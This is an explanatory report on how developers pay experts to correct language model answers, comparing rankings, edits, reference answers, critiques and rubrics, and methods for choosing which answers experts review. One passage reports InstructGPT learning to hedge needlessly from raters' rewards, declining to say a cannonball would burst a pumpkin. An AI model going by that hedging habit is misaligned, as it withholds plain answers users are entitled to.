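# Expert correction of language model answers: methods, costs and limits

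## What expert correction of model answers is

Expert correction of model answers is a way to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer pays people with recognised training or long practice in a field to review a model's answers in that field. The expert may edit an answer, write a better one from scratch, comment on its faults or grade it against a list of criteria. The developer uses the results to train and test the next version of the model.

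Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, corrects model answers through Mercor, a company that finds experts for AI developers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how she draws on cases from her own practice. She may ask what a parent might ask about a child with a cough or fever, or use the jargon of a hospital intake form. The model's answers occasionally include something she would not have thought of. When an answer strikes her as misleading or alarmist, she writes a safer one.

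### The two stages of training

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to come next. It learns to do this in a first stage called pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of human writing and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of grammar and many facts, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that it also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

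A base model does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with similar writing assignments. Given a piece of code and a question about the purpose of one of its lists, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 gets the code question right about half the time. The failures make sense for a text predictor, since many web pages list one exercise after another.

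In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the base model further on answers that people have written or chosen, so that it responds to requests.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody writes a good answer to a prompt, and the model learns to reproduce it token by token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as imitation of expert behaviour. The quality of the written answers seems to matter more than their number. *REALM* (2026), a study of training on the work of annotators of uneven skill, cites earlier research in which a small, carefully chosen set worked as well as sets many times larger. That finding is much of the reason a developer might pay a specialist.

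People can also compare answers instead of writing them. Two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one, make a preference pair. A developer can use thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In reinforcement learning, the developer then has the language model write answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, the developer can write a fixed rule to score answers instead of using a reward model. When the scores are based on human judgements, the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

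According to *WildTrace* (2026), modern post-training typically combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. An expert can write answers for the model to copy in SFT, choose the better of two answers for DPO, or set the standard for scoring answers in reinforcement learning.

### From post-editing to specialist contractors

Correcting machine-written text is a much older practice than chatbots. IBM and Georgetown University gave a first demonstration of machine translation in 1954. The first researchers in the field expected poor results and planned from the start for human translators to correct the output, which translators call post-editing. *History and Present State of Machine Translation* adds that these researchers, who knew the concept of feedback from engineering, hoped to improve their systems in rounds, each starting from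 the faults of the last.

The European Commission acquired the Systran translation system in 1976, mainly so that its own translators could work by correcting machine printouts. Pigott (1981), in *Feedback from Translators in High-Quality Machine Translation*, reports that early tests looked promising for raw translations that readers only wanted to scan for information. It was much harder to give professional translators something worth correcting.

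A post-edit primarily helps the reader of that translation, but it can also be used as training data because it pairs a faulty text with a corrected one. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, cites work from 2014 that used post-edits to improve a translation model directly, and later systems that learned to make the edits themselves.

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, was the turning point for general-purpose models. RLHF had already been used for simulated robots and Atari games, and then for summaries. OpenAI applied it to whatever its customers asked. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 training prompts. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking produces many preference pairs at once, since an order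 of nine answers contains 36 of them.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented material at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the raters belonged to the team that had produced the training data, so they could be expected to favor answers that matched their own taste. But a second group of contractors who had produced none of the data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

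These contractors were not subject-matter experts, and OpenAI had not looked for any. Its screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive content, how they handled it in writing, and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. None of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves had a doctorate. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This rule was sensible because it kept uninformed rankings out of the data, but it also meant that the questions most in need of a specialist were the most likely to go uncorrected.

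InstructGPT shows that a model can pick up its correctors' bad habits along with their good ones. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and the contractors may have rewarded hedging, which taught the reward model to score it highly.

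Since then developers have moved towards specialists, plausibly because the remaining faults are harder to see. Anyone can tell that a list of writing assignments is not a story about a frog, but a fluent answer with the wrong drug dose looks fine to most readers. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes how experts at Mercor write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answers. Even finding a failure can be difficult. The same article reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, but the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

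It is hard to say how far the shift has gone, because many of the figures come from companies that sell the service. Mercor's chief executive claims a network of more than 100,000 professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* puts experts at 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, which would mean that most participants there are generalists. Mercor still recruits generalists too, for instance to look for errors in AI search results, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. So specialists have mostly joined the general annotators rather than replaced them.

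### The correction loop

Details differ between developers, but the work has a common order:

1. **Sample.** The developer puts prompts to the current model and collects its answers, often several for each prompt.
2. **Select.** Experts cannot read everything, so the developer picks the answers on which their time is likely to do most good.
3. **Correct.** An expert says how each selected answer should have been different.
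4. **Check.** Somebody else reviews the correction, since experts also make mistakes.
5. **Train.** The developer trains the model on the corrections that pass.
6. **Test.** The new model answers prompts that played no part in its training, and the developer compares the results with those of the old one.

Then the loop starts again with the new model.

Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a six-week-old baby, and the model recommends rest, fluids and a call to the doctor if the fever lasts three days. A baby that young with a fever needs medical attention the same day, though the advice might be adequate for an older child. A paediatrician who corrects that advice and keeps the rest of the answer has made an edit. If she discards the answer and writes her own, hers is a reference answer. Her note explaining the fault is a critique, and the requirement to recommend same-day medical attention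 could become one item in a rubric, a list of separately checkable criteria. The developer can use her edit as a target for SFT, or pair it with the original as preference data.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) at New York University ran a small version of the central steps in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote a comment on each summary. The model then used each comment to write 20 revised summaries, a program selected the one closest in meaning to the comment, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected summaries. On 100 new posts, human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the posters' own 51% of the time. The figure was 44% when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the uncorrected summaries instead.

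Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so this gap is suggestive at best. There is stronger evidence that the comments influenced the rewrites. The selected rewrites included points from the comment in 72% of cases, compared with 15% for rewrites that the model made without seeing the comment. However, the task was to summarise Reddit posts, which, unlike paediatrics, did not involve specialist knowledge.

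The repetition matters because corrections go out of date. They describe the faults of the model that gave the answers, and after training the new model has somewhat different faults. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their comparison and training steps could continue indefinitely, with new rankings of the latest model's answers each time. In practice they did little of this, and most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had only been through SFT.

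### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

People often describe this work as keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase is confusing because they use it for at least three arrangements with quite different effects.

*Correction during development* changes the model. No user is waiting for the answer that the paediatrician corrects, and any benefit comes later, in the answers that the next version gives to all users.

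In *approval in use*, a professional reads a single output and corrects it if needed before anyone relies on it, as the Commission's translators did with their printouts, or as a doctor might with a drafted letter to a patient. The check protects the recipient of that letter, but it does not change the model unless somebody collects the corrections and trains the model on them.

*Feedback from ordinary users* can also change the model. *Bridging the Gap* describes a chatbot for casual conversation whose developers deployed it and then fine-tuned it on what people said to it. This is reasonable for small talk, since the users are competent speakers. But a parent who asks about a baby's fever is poorly placed to tell whether the reply is correct, and may well prefer a reassuring one.

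This report covers correction during a model's development, which overlaps somewhat with its ordinary use. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, for example, came from OpenAI's customers, though contractors judged the answers. The report discusses professionals who approve drafts at work only where there is evidence of how many errors they catch.

### Few corrections, many questions

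The main difficulty with expert correction is scale. A doctor who needs fifteen minutes to read an answer, look up the current guideline and correct the text can correct four answers an hour, or 160 in a full working week. A widely used model answers millions of questions on all sorts of topics. Hiring more doctors helps, but no realistic number could correct that many answers, and doctors would be little help with subjects outside medicine, such as tenancy law. Ouyang and colleagues called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task it performs, even though their contractors were generalists.

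Expert correction is only worthwhile if it also improves answers that no expert has seen. There is some evidence that it does. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and to answer questions about code, although about 96% of its training data was in English and only a tiny part was code. But the researchers did not measure this ability systematically, and the model often replied in English to prompts in other languages. The model also carried over a fairly general skill, doing what the prompt asks. Specialist knowledge may well carry over less. Learning to send a feverish six-week-old to a doctor teaches a model nothing obvious about how two heart drugs interact, so the expert may have to spend separate time on each.

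## Choosing what the expert should produce

An expert who finds a fault in a model's answer can rank the answer against another one, edit it, write her own, criticise it or draw up a rubric. These options differ a good deal in how long they take and in what the model can learn from them. A ranking may take just a minute, but it shows only which answer she prefers. A rubric probably takes much longer, but the developer can use it to grade every later answer to the same question.

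### One wrong answer, five corrections

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, twists her ankle and asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen. The model replies that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin as long as she takes it with food. It also tells her to rest, ice and raise the ankle.

The advice about the ankle is fine, but the advice about ibuprofen is dangerous. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining and makes it harder for blood to clot, so taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The developer also has a second answer from the model, which says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin at a low dose for a few days. A pharmacist could correct the model in any of these ways:

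| Product | What the pharmacist hands over |
|---|---|
| Ranking | The second answer is better than the first. |
| Edit | The first answer with new advice on painkillers: avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding, and take paracetamol instead. The ankle advice stays as it was. |
| Reference answer | Her own reply. It advises against ibuprofen, asks whether the woman has already taken any, lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care, suggests paracetamol and tells her to contact her warfarin clinic if she needs it for more than a few days. |
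| Critique | "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Advise against it, explain why and suggest paracetamol." |
| Rubric | Advises against ibuprofen: 10 points. Explains the bleeding risk: 5. Suggests paracetamol: 4. Lists signs of bleeding: 4. Tells her to stop taking warfarin: minus 10. |

### Rankings

The pharmacist's ranking is reasonable, since a low dose for a few days is probably less dangerous, but it rewards an answer that is still wrong. A model trained on it might just learn to mention low doses. A choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and it does not show which of their many differences mattered. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, argue that a choice between two poor texts does nothing to improve a model, and add that the usual procedure does not let annotators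 reject both.

The advantage of rankings is speed. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had the same people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, critique a third, and write an ideal summary of their own, for several thousand posts. The choice took 61.5 seconds on average, the critique 182.5 and the summary 195.5.

However, the summaries could be no longer than 48 tokens, and the task required no specialist knowledge. A pharmacist may have to look up an interaction before she can even rank two answers. The lookup takes the same time whatever she then produces, so rankings probably save a smaller share of her time than they did with the summaries.

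Rankings make most sense when at least one answer is already acceptable and the rest is a matter of judgement, such as tone or the order of points. An expert can often recognise the better answer then without being able to say why.

Meta collected edits as well as rankings when it trained Llama 3, a family of models released in 2024. Annotators compared answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. Meta then encouraged them to improve the chosen answer, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback so that it could revise the answer itself. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. With this extra step, the pharmacist could prefer the low-dose answer and still make clear that it was wrong.

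### Edits

An edit shows where the fault is and what should replace it. It also implies that the expert accepts the rest, or at least did not think it worth changing. When the developer pairs the edited answer with the original as preference data, the two texts differ only where the expert changed something. In the ibuprofen example, the ankle advice is identical in both, so the model cannot wrongly learn that this advice makes one answer better.

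Chakrabarty and colleagues collected a large set of such edits for creative writing. They took published paragraphs, mostly from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and had a model turn each one into a writing instruction. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote new paragraphs from these instructions. In a pilot study, eight writers edited 200 of these paragraphs and labelled each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories.

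In the main study, 18 writers with formal training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words each. They made 8,035 edits. Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of them, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The remaining categories were purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tenses and "other", which the writers chose only ten times. The shares were similar for all three models.

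An expert typically spent three hours on a batch of 25 paragraphs and earned $100, or about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph. Seven minutes is more than twice as long as a critique took in the study of Reddit summaries, though the paragraphs were several times longer.

The edits improved the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 12 of the writers to rank three versions of a paragraph without knowing how they differed: the original, one edited by a writer, and one edited by the model. No one judged a paragraph they had seen before. The writer's version came first in 65% of 600 rankings, and the original came last in 60%. The judges had much the same training as the editors, so general readers might see a smaller difference.

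The experiment also suggests that the most valuable part of an expert's edit is the rewriting, rather than the marking of faults. For half of the paragraphs, the researchers showed the model which passages the writer had marked as faulty. For the other half, the model had to find the faults itself. Its edited versions had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases, so knowing where the faults were did not help it, and the difficulty lay in writing something better. In one draft, where a character's irritation "slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm", the writer added the thought that, with so much noise, she could not be the only one awake, while the model added a "trance-like state".

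In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs from an enlarged collection, treating the edited version as the better one. The best model picked the better of two texts 74% of the time on a benchmark of writing quality, while most of the general-purpose models they tested did little better than chance. This suggests that 1,000 edited paragraphs contain a fair amount of information about good writing, although about a quarter of the benchmark came from the same collection of edits, which may have raised the model's score.

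*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) describes an editing project with a wider range of tasks, including summaries and factual questions. The project was meant to test programs that detect machine-written text, but a developer could organise the editing in much the same way. Twenty-five annotators and two lead editors worked on answers from ten open models. An annotator read the prompt and the answer, checked the facts if necessary, edited the answer and proofread the result. A lead editor then checked every submission. Pay averaged $20 an hour.

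The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of an answer. Annotators could skip an answer if it needed no changes, needed too many, or did not follow the prompt closely. They changed about 70% of each answer on average. Several said that the range was hard to keep to, and that rewriting a whole section often worked better than fixing parts of it.

*Beemo* calls its annotators experts, but their expertise was in language. They were native English speakers with experience of refining model answers, and many had backgrounds in writing, editing or translation. Such an editor could look up ibuprofen and warfarin, but the original answer is fluent and confidently worded, so she might see no reason to check it.

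The rule for skipping answers also makes sense for specialists, since editing works best when an answer is mostly sound and has faults in only a few places. But developers should keep the skipped answers. Those that needed no changes can serve as examples of good work, and those too poor to edit show where a specialist should write a new answer.

### Reference answers and critiques

In the reference answer, the pharmacist asks whether the woman has already taken ibuprofen and mentions the signs of bleeding. Both are missing from the model's two answers. The main reason to pay for a reference answer is that the expert can include what the model left out. Writing a new answer is the right choice when the model's answer has the wrong structure or misses the point of the question, because little of it is worth keeping.

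A reference answer does not show what was wrong with the model's own attempt, because the two differ in nearly every sentence and many of the differences are only stylistic. It is also slow to write. Meta used only small amounts of human-curated material in this part of Llama 3's training and took most of the answers from the model itself, using a reward model to pick the best of several attempts.

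In a critique, the expert explains why the answer should change, and the model does the rewriting. With the other products, the model has to infer the reason. Critiques suit an expert who knows her subject but writes slowly. Writing a critique saved only 13 seconds on very short summaries, but it should save more on a long answer with one serious fault. Some projects divide the work further, such as Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, for which separate groups of people write the critiques and make the edits.

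Scheurer and colleagues repeated their earlier trial of critiques on a larger scale. This time hired annotators named the most important shortcoming of each summary, and the model judged which of its five revisions best followed the critique. The selected revision addressed the annotator's main point 57% of the time, compared with 31% when the model revised its summaries without seeing the critique.

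The effect on overall quality was smaller. Evaluators preferred the model's revision to its first summary 59% of the time when it revised without a critique, and 64% when it had one. Selecting the best of five revisions raised this to 69%. Much of the gain therefore came from having the model revise its summary, which requires no expert.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 of the selected revisions. Evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on 5,000 summaries that people had written from scratch. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance, although the critique-based method also scored higher with smaller amounts of data.

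Even a tie would be surprising, because the human-written summaries were generally better. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions were easier for the model to imitate. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 did assign the revisions a higher probability than the human-written summaries, as expected for text from a related model. By the same reasoning, edits should work better than reference answers, because an edited answer keeps most of the model's wording.

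Critiques and rankings also seem to complement each other. The researchers had the model trained on revisions write 64 summaries of each post, then used a reward model trained on the annotators' choices to pick the best one. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time.

A critique may be more useful when the expert states what the answer should include. In their earlier trial with 100 critiques, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned a model that did better than InstructGPT, but they could not repeat this with 100 critiques from hired annotators. The researchers had written the first set themselves and had often stated what the summary should include. They think this may explain much of the difference. "This is unsafe" is a valid criticism of the ibuprofen answer, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead, as "advise against ibuprofen and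 suggest paracetamol" does.

The model also has to be able to follow the critique. In a simple test, researchers asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest alone. The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for one with 6.7 billion parameters. Current models follow instructions far more reliably, so critiques are probably more useful now than these experiments suggest. But *Can AI writing be salvaged?* shows that a model may be unable to write a good passage even when the bad one has been pinpointed, in which case the expert has to write it.

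### Rubrics

Unlike the other four products, which concern particular answers, a rubric concerns the question, so it also applies to answers that the model has not yet given. The pharmacist's rubric deducts points for telling the woman to stop taking warfarin, which could itself be dangerous, although neither answer did so. A rubric also shows how serious each fault is, whereas an edit that removes the advice to take ibuprofen and adds the signs of bleeding does not show that the first change matters far more.

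A rubric suits questions that many people ask in slightly different forms, and questions with several good answers that share little wording. A developer can test each new version of the model against the same criteria, or use the scores as a reward in training. Of the five options, a rubric probably takes the longest to write, because the expert has to foresee mistakes and decide on weights. That time is easier to justify the more often the developer uses the rubric.

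Rubrics are less suitable when experts recognise a fault but cannot agree on what it is. Three of the writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues edited the same 50 paragraphs. The overlap between the passages they marked averaged 0.57, where 1 would mean they had marked the same text. It fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same category of fault. For example, one writer called a phrase a cliché and another called it unnecessary exposition. Either description could be right, and both writers wanted the phrase removed. With prose like this, experts can record their judgement by editing, without having to agree on a criterion.

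### Anchoring on the draft

Suppose the pharmacist edits the first answer. She replaces the dangerous sentence, sees that the ankle advice is correct and moves on to the next case. The edited answer is accurate, but it still does not say which signs of bleeding need urgent care. The draft did not mention them, so it contained no error about them for her to correct. If she had written the answer from scratch, she might well have included them.

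Anchoring means that the editor's result stays close to the draft, including its structure and omissions. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write spoken descriptions of visual material, cites earlier research in which editors accepted flawed machine text or changed it only slightly when they should have rebuilt it. It also cites evidence from translation that fixing a poor draft can take more effort than starting from scratch. A bad draft can therefore slow the expert down as well as make her answer worse.

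The editing projects show signs of anchoring too. Of the creative writers' edits, 74% were replacements, 18% were deletions and only 8% were insertions. According to an automatic measure of similarity, 70% of the replacements and insertions kept the original meaning, though the researchers admit that their cut-off was rather arbitrary. They also note that editing one paragraph at a time may miss faults of structure or theme.

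In *Beemo*, the core content of an answer stayed the same even when the editors changed most of the wording. The models' answers averaged 216 tokens and the edited versions 184, while people who answered the same prompts from scratch averaged 153. The edited average fell between the other two in all five types of task. For factual questions without a source text, the averages were 186 for the models, 128 for the edited versions and 89 for people writing from scratch. Artemova and colleagues took the human-written answers from an existing dataset, so some of the difference may be due to different writers and instructions. But we would expect the same pattern if editors trimmed a long draft without asking how long the answer needed to be.

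Omissions matter because they are common. In the 2023 study of Reddit summaries, 77% of critiques concerned coverage, meaning important information that the summary had left out or failed to convey, and 16% concerned accuracy. Summaries that people wrote from scratch addressed the critique's main point 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the model's revisions. This comparison somewhat overstates the human writers' advantage, because the same annotator wrote both the critique and the summary for each post and would naturally include whatever she had just criticized. It also doesn't show how well a human editor would have done, because the model made the revisions.

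However, experts may be less prone to anchoring than other people. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) examined how people edit scientific abstracts. On average, participants changed AI-written abstracts less, but those with doctorates changed them substantially more. The study suggests that experience of academic writing may help people recognise the peculiarities of AI text. *Beemo*'s editors also edited heavily, changing about twice as much as the guidelines recommended. But more editing doesn't prove independence, because an editor can change every sentence and still leave out what the draft left out.

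An edit is meant to be partly anchored to the model's answer. The pharmacist should keep the ankle advice, and if she rewrote everything, she would lose the close comparison that makes edits useful for training. Anchoring is a problem only when she keeps something without having considered it.

Neither *Beemo* nor the study of creative writers had the same people edit some answers and write others from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much anchoring worsens edited answers. Anchoring probably matters more in medicine than in fiction, because a reader can enjoy a paragraph without the details its author left out, but the woman with the twisted ankle needs to know that black stools are a reason to seek urgent care.

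An easy precaution is to show the expert the question before the draft and have her list what a good answer must contain. She can then check the draft against her list, which is also a rough rubric. If the draft covers most of the points, she edits it, and if most are missing, she writes her own answer.

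## Selecting the answers that an expert should see

Drawing answers at random is the simplest way to select them, but it wastes most of an expert's time, because most answers from a good model are acceptable and she can only confirm them. Suppose one medical answer in 50 contains a serious error. A doctor who reviews four answers an hour will find one such error every twelve and a half hours on average. The waste grows as the model improves, since halving the error rate doubles the time she needs to find each error.

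Random choice is inefficient for rankings too. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several ways to choose which pairs of answers people should compare. The best one worked like a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records, and did significantly better than the alternatives when the budget was small. This makes sense, because we learn little from comparing an excellent answer with a terrible one.

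### One message in ten thousand

Random sampling is impractical for finding rare events. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A clinician who reads 30 randomly chosen messages an hour would need about 333 hours on average, or more than eight working weeks, to find one such message.

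A filter helps a great deal even if most of the messages it flags are false alarms. A filter might flag 95% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly ignore 99% of all other messages (its specificity). In a million messages with 100 true cases, it would flag 95 of those cases and 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which is 9,999 false alarms. About one flagged message in 106 would then be a true case, and the clinician would find one every 3.5 hours.

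Her reading time depends mostly on the false alarms. With a specificity of 99.9%, one flagged message in 12 would be a true case, and she would find one about every 23 minutes. Perfect sensitivity would barely change her reading time, but it would catch the five cases per million that the filter misses. In practice, raising sensitivity tends to lower specificity. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

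The 0.01% is a rough estimate that OpenAI expects to revise. It also measures how often users send these messages, not how often the model answers them badly. If the model answered nine in ten of them well, the clinician would need about 35 hours to find an answer to correct, even with the filter.

### Complaints and doubt

User complaints take the least work to collect, since the users do the searching, but users can only complain about faults they notice. If a model wrongly tells a woman who takes warfarin that ibuprofen is safe with food, and the answer is clear and friendly, she has no reason to click the thumbs-down button. Users may well click it when the model correctly tells them that antibiotics won't cure a cold. Complaints help find answers that are rude, broken or off-topic, but correcting those rarely requires an expert.

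A developer can also use the model's own uncertainty to select answers for review, either by asking the model how confident it is or by asking it the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used agreement to divide work between a model and people at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. A model with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took the majority verdict and used the share of judgments that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

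The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

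The 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence were 15% of the total but contained about 111 of its 236 wrong verdicts. A reviewer who checked only these would find about three times as many errors per hour as one who checked verdicts at random.

A later study, which Jain also worked on, had less success. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and signs of deception by a model. The raters' majority answer was right and the model's wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers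 were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the human or AI source alone, whichever was better.

One reason is that the models' stated confidence was only a weak guide to whether their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini about 68%, where chance would be 50%. The rules also had to work across very different tasks, whereas Jain and colleagues had a single task and a model trained for it.

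Neither result rules out using low confidence to choose which answers a specialist should check. Both studies used raters from Prolific, who were often wrong themselves and so could replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. A pharmacist is less likely to do that, though the time she spends confirming a correct answer is still wasted.

### Predicting an edit

A more direct approach is to predict whether the expert would change the answer. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) study this in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*. Their "editor", who could be a human expert or a stronger model, is expensive to consult and either confirms an answer or changes it. A selector can waste the editor's time on answers that the editor only confirms, or skip answers that the editor would have changed. The aim is to minimize these skips while keeping confirmations below a set limit and the cost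 of reviews within a budget.

If the probability of an edit were known for every answer, the best policy would be to send an answer *z* to the editor when

η(*z*) > α + β × *c*(*z*)

Here η(*z*) is the probability that the expert would change the answer, *c*(*z*) is the time her review takes, and α and β are the same for all answers. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.1 for every five minutes. A short answer that takes five minutes to check should go to her if the probability of an edit is above 0.3. A long derivation that takes half an hour would need a probability above 0.8.

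The developer has to estimate these probabilities, and learns the truth only about answers the editor has seen. The researchers' algorithm, EDIT, estimates the probability for each answer with a score between 0 and 1. If the editor confirms too many answers in one batch, it raises α for the next. It raises β only as much as it must to stay within the budget.

Mirrokni and colleagues tested three kinds of score. For the learned score, a small language model turns the question and answer into a list of 384 numbers, and a simple classifier learns from past edits which patterns in those numbers tend to indicate that an answer needs correction. The model's own score is the answering model's estimate of the probability that a human would edit its answer. The third score is a random number, used as a control. They also compared EDIT with a simpler method, in which the model reads a whole batch of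 answers and chooses which ones to send to the expert.

Llama 3.3 70B answered questions from four benchmarks. In each of 250 rounds, the selector received ten answers and could send up to five to the editor. An answer needed an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark. The table shows the share of answers needing an edit that each method found.

| Benchmark | Answers needing an edit | Learned score | Model's own score | Random score | Model chooses from batch |
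|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27% | 78% | 69% | 15% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic fields) | 47% | 70% | 29% | 40% | 24% |
| PopQA (facts, often obscure) | 56% | 41% | 28% | 11% | 22% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46% | 64% | 62% | 47% | 31% |

The learned score found the most edits on every benchmark. On GPQA it used the full budget of 1,250 reviews, and 59% of them led to an edit. When Llama selected answers from the batch, it sent only about 780 for review, and 45% of those needed an edit, roughly the same share as in a random sample. The learned score found 64% of the errors, which is only a moderate improvement over the half or so that a developer should find by reviewing half of all answers at random.

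The learned score isn't always best. When Qwen3-32B wrote the answers instead, selecting answers by its own score caught 94% of the needed edits in mathematics, compared with 81% for the learned score.

The test may also overstate how well the learned score works. The researchers drew 2,500 answers per benchmark, with replacement, from a fixed pool. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so the same answers must have come up repeatedly, and the classifier could partly have learned to recognise answers that the editor had already corrected.

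The limit on confirmations is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers prove that, with their settings, the average share of confirmations per round can exceed the limit by at most 4.4 percentage points. But this average counts a round in which the editor receives nothing as having no confirmations, so the share among the answers actually sent can be higher. The limit for MATH-500 was about 50%, yet 75% of the answers sent with the random score needed no edit.

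No experts edited answers for the main experiments. In a check of 200 answers, a human annotator agreed with the benchmark 96.5% of the time about whether an edit was needed, so wrong answers are a fair stand-in for answers that need editing on questions like these. It is less clear how well EDIT would work in a live service, where far fewer than a quarter of answers may need correction and the fault is often an omission. Mirrokni and colleagues did not train a model on the edits, so we don't know whether the edits EDIT finds are the most useful for training.

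### Dividing labels between people and models

Selection also matters for preference data, because a model can label the pairs that no person sees. HyPER, from *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda et al. (2024), was an early router for this purpose. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the most promising mixture. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that Miranda et al. did not establish whether the benefit carries over to DPO or reinforcement learning.

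In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for labels that are probably wrong. A general-purpose model labels the better answer in each pair, and the researchers train a reward model on these labels. A label is suspect if the reward model scores the supposedly better answer only slightly higher than the other, or lower. People relabel some of the suspect pairs, the researchers retrain the reward model, and the process repeats. Where the label and the scores disagree most, the researchers reverse the label without asking people to check it.

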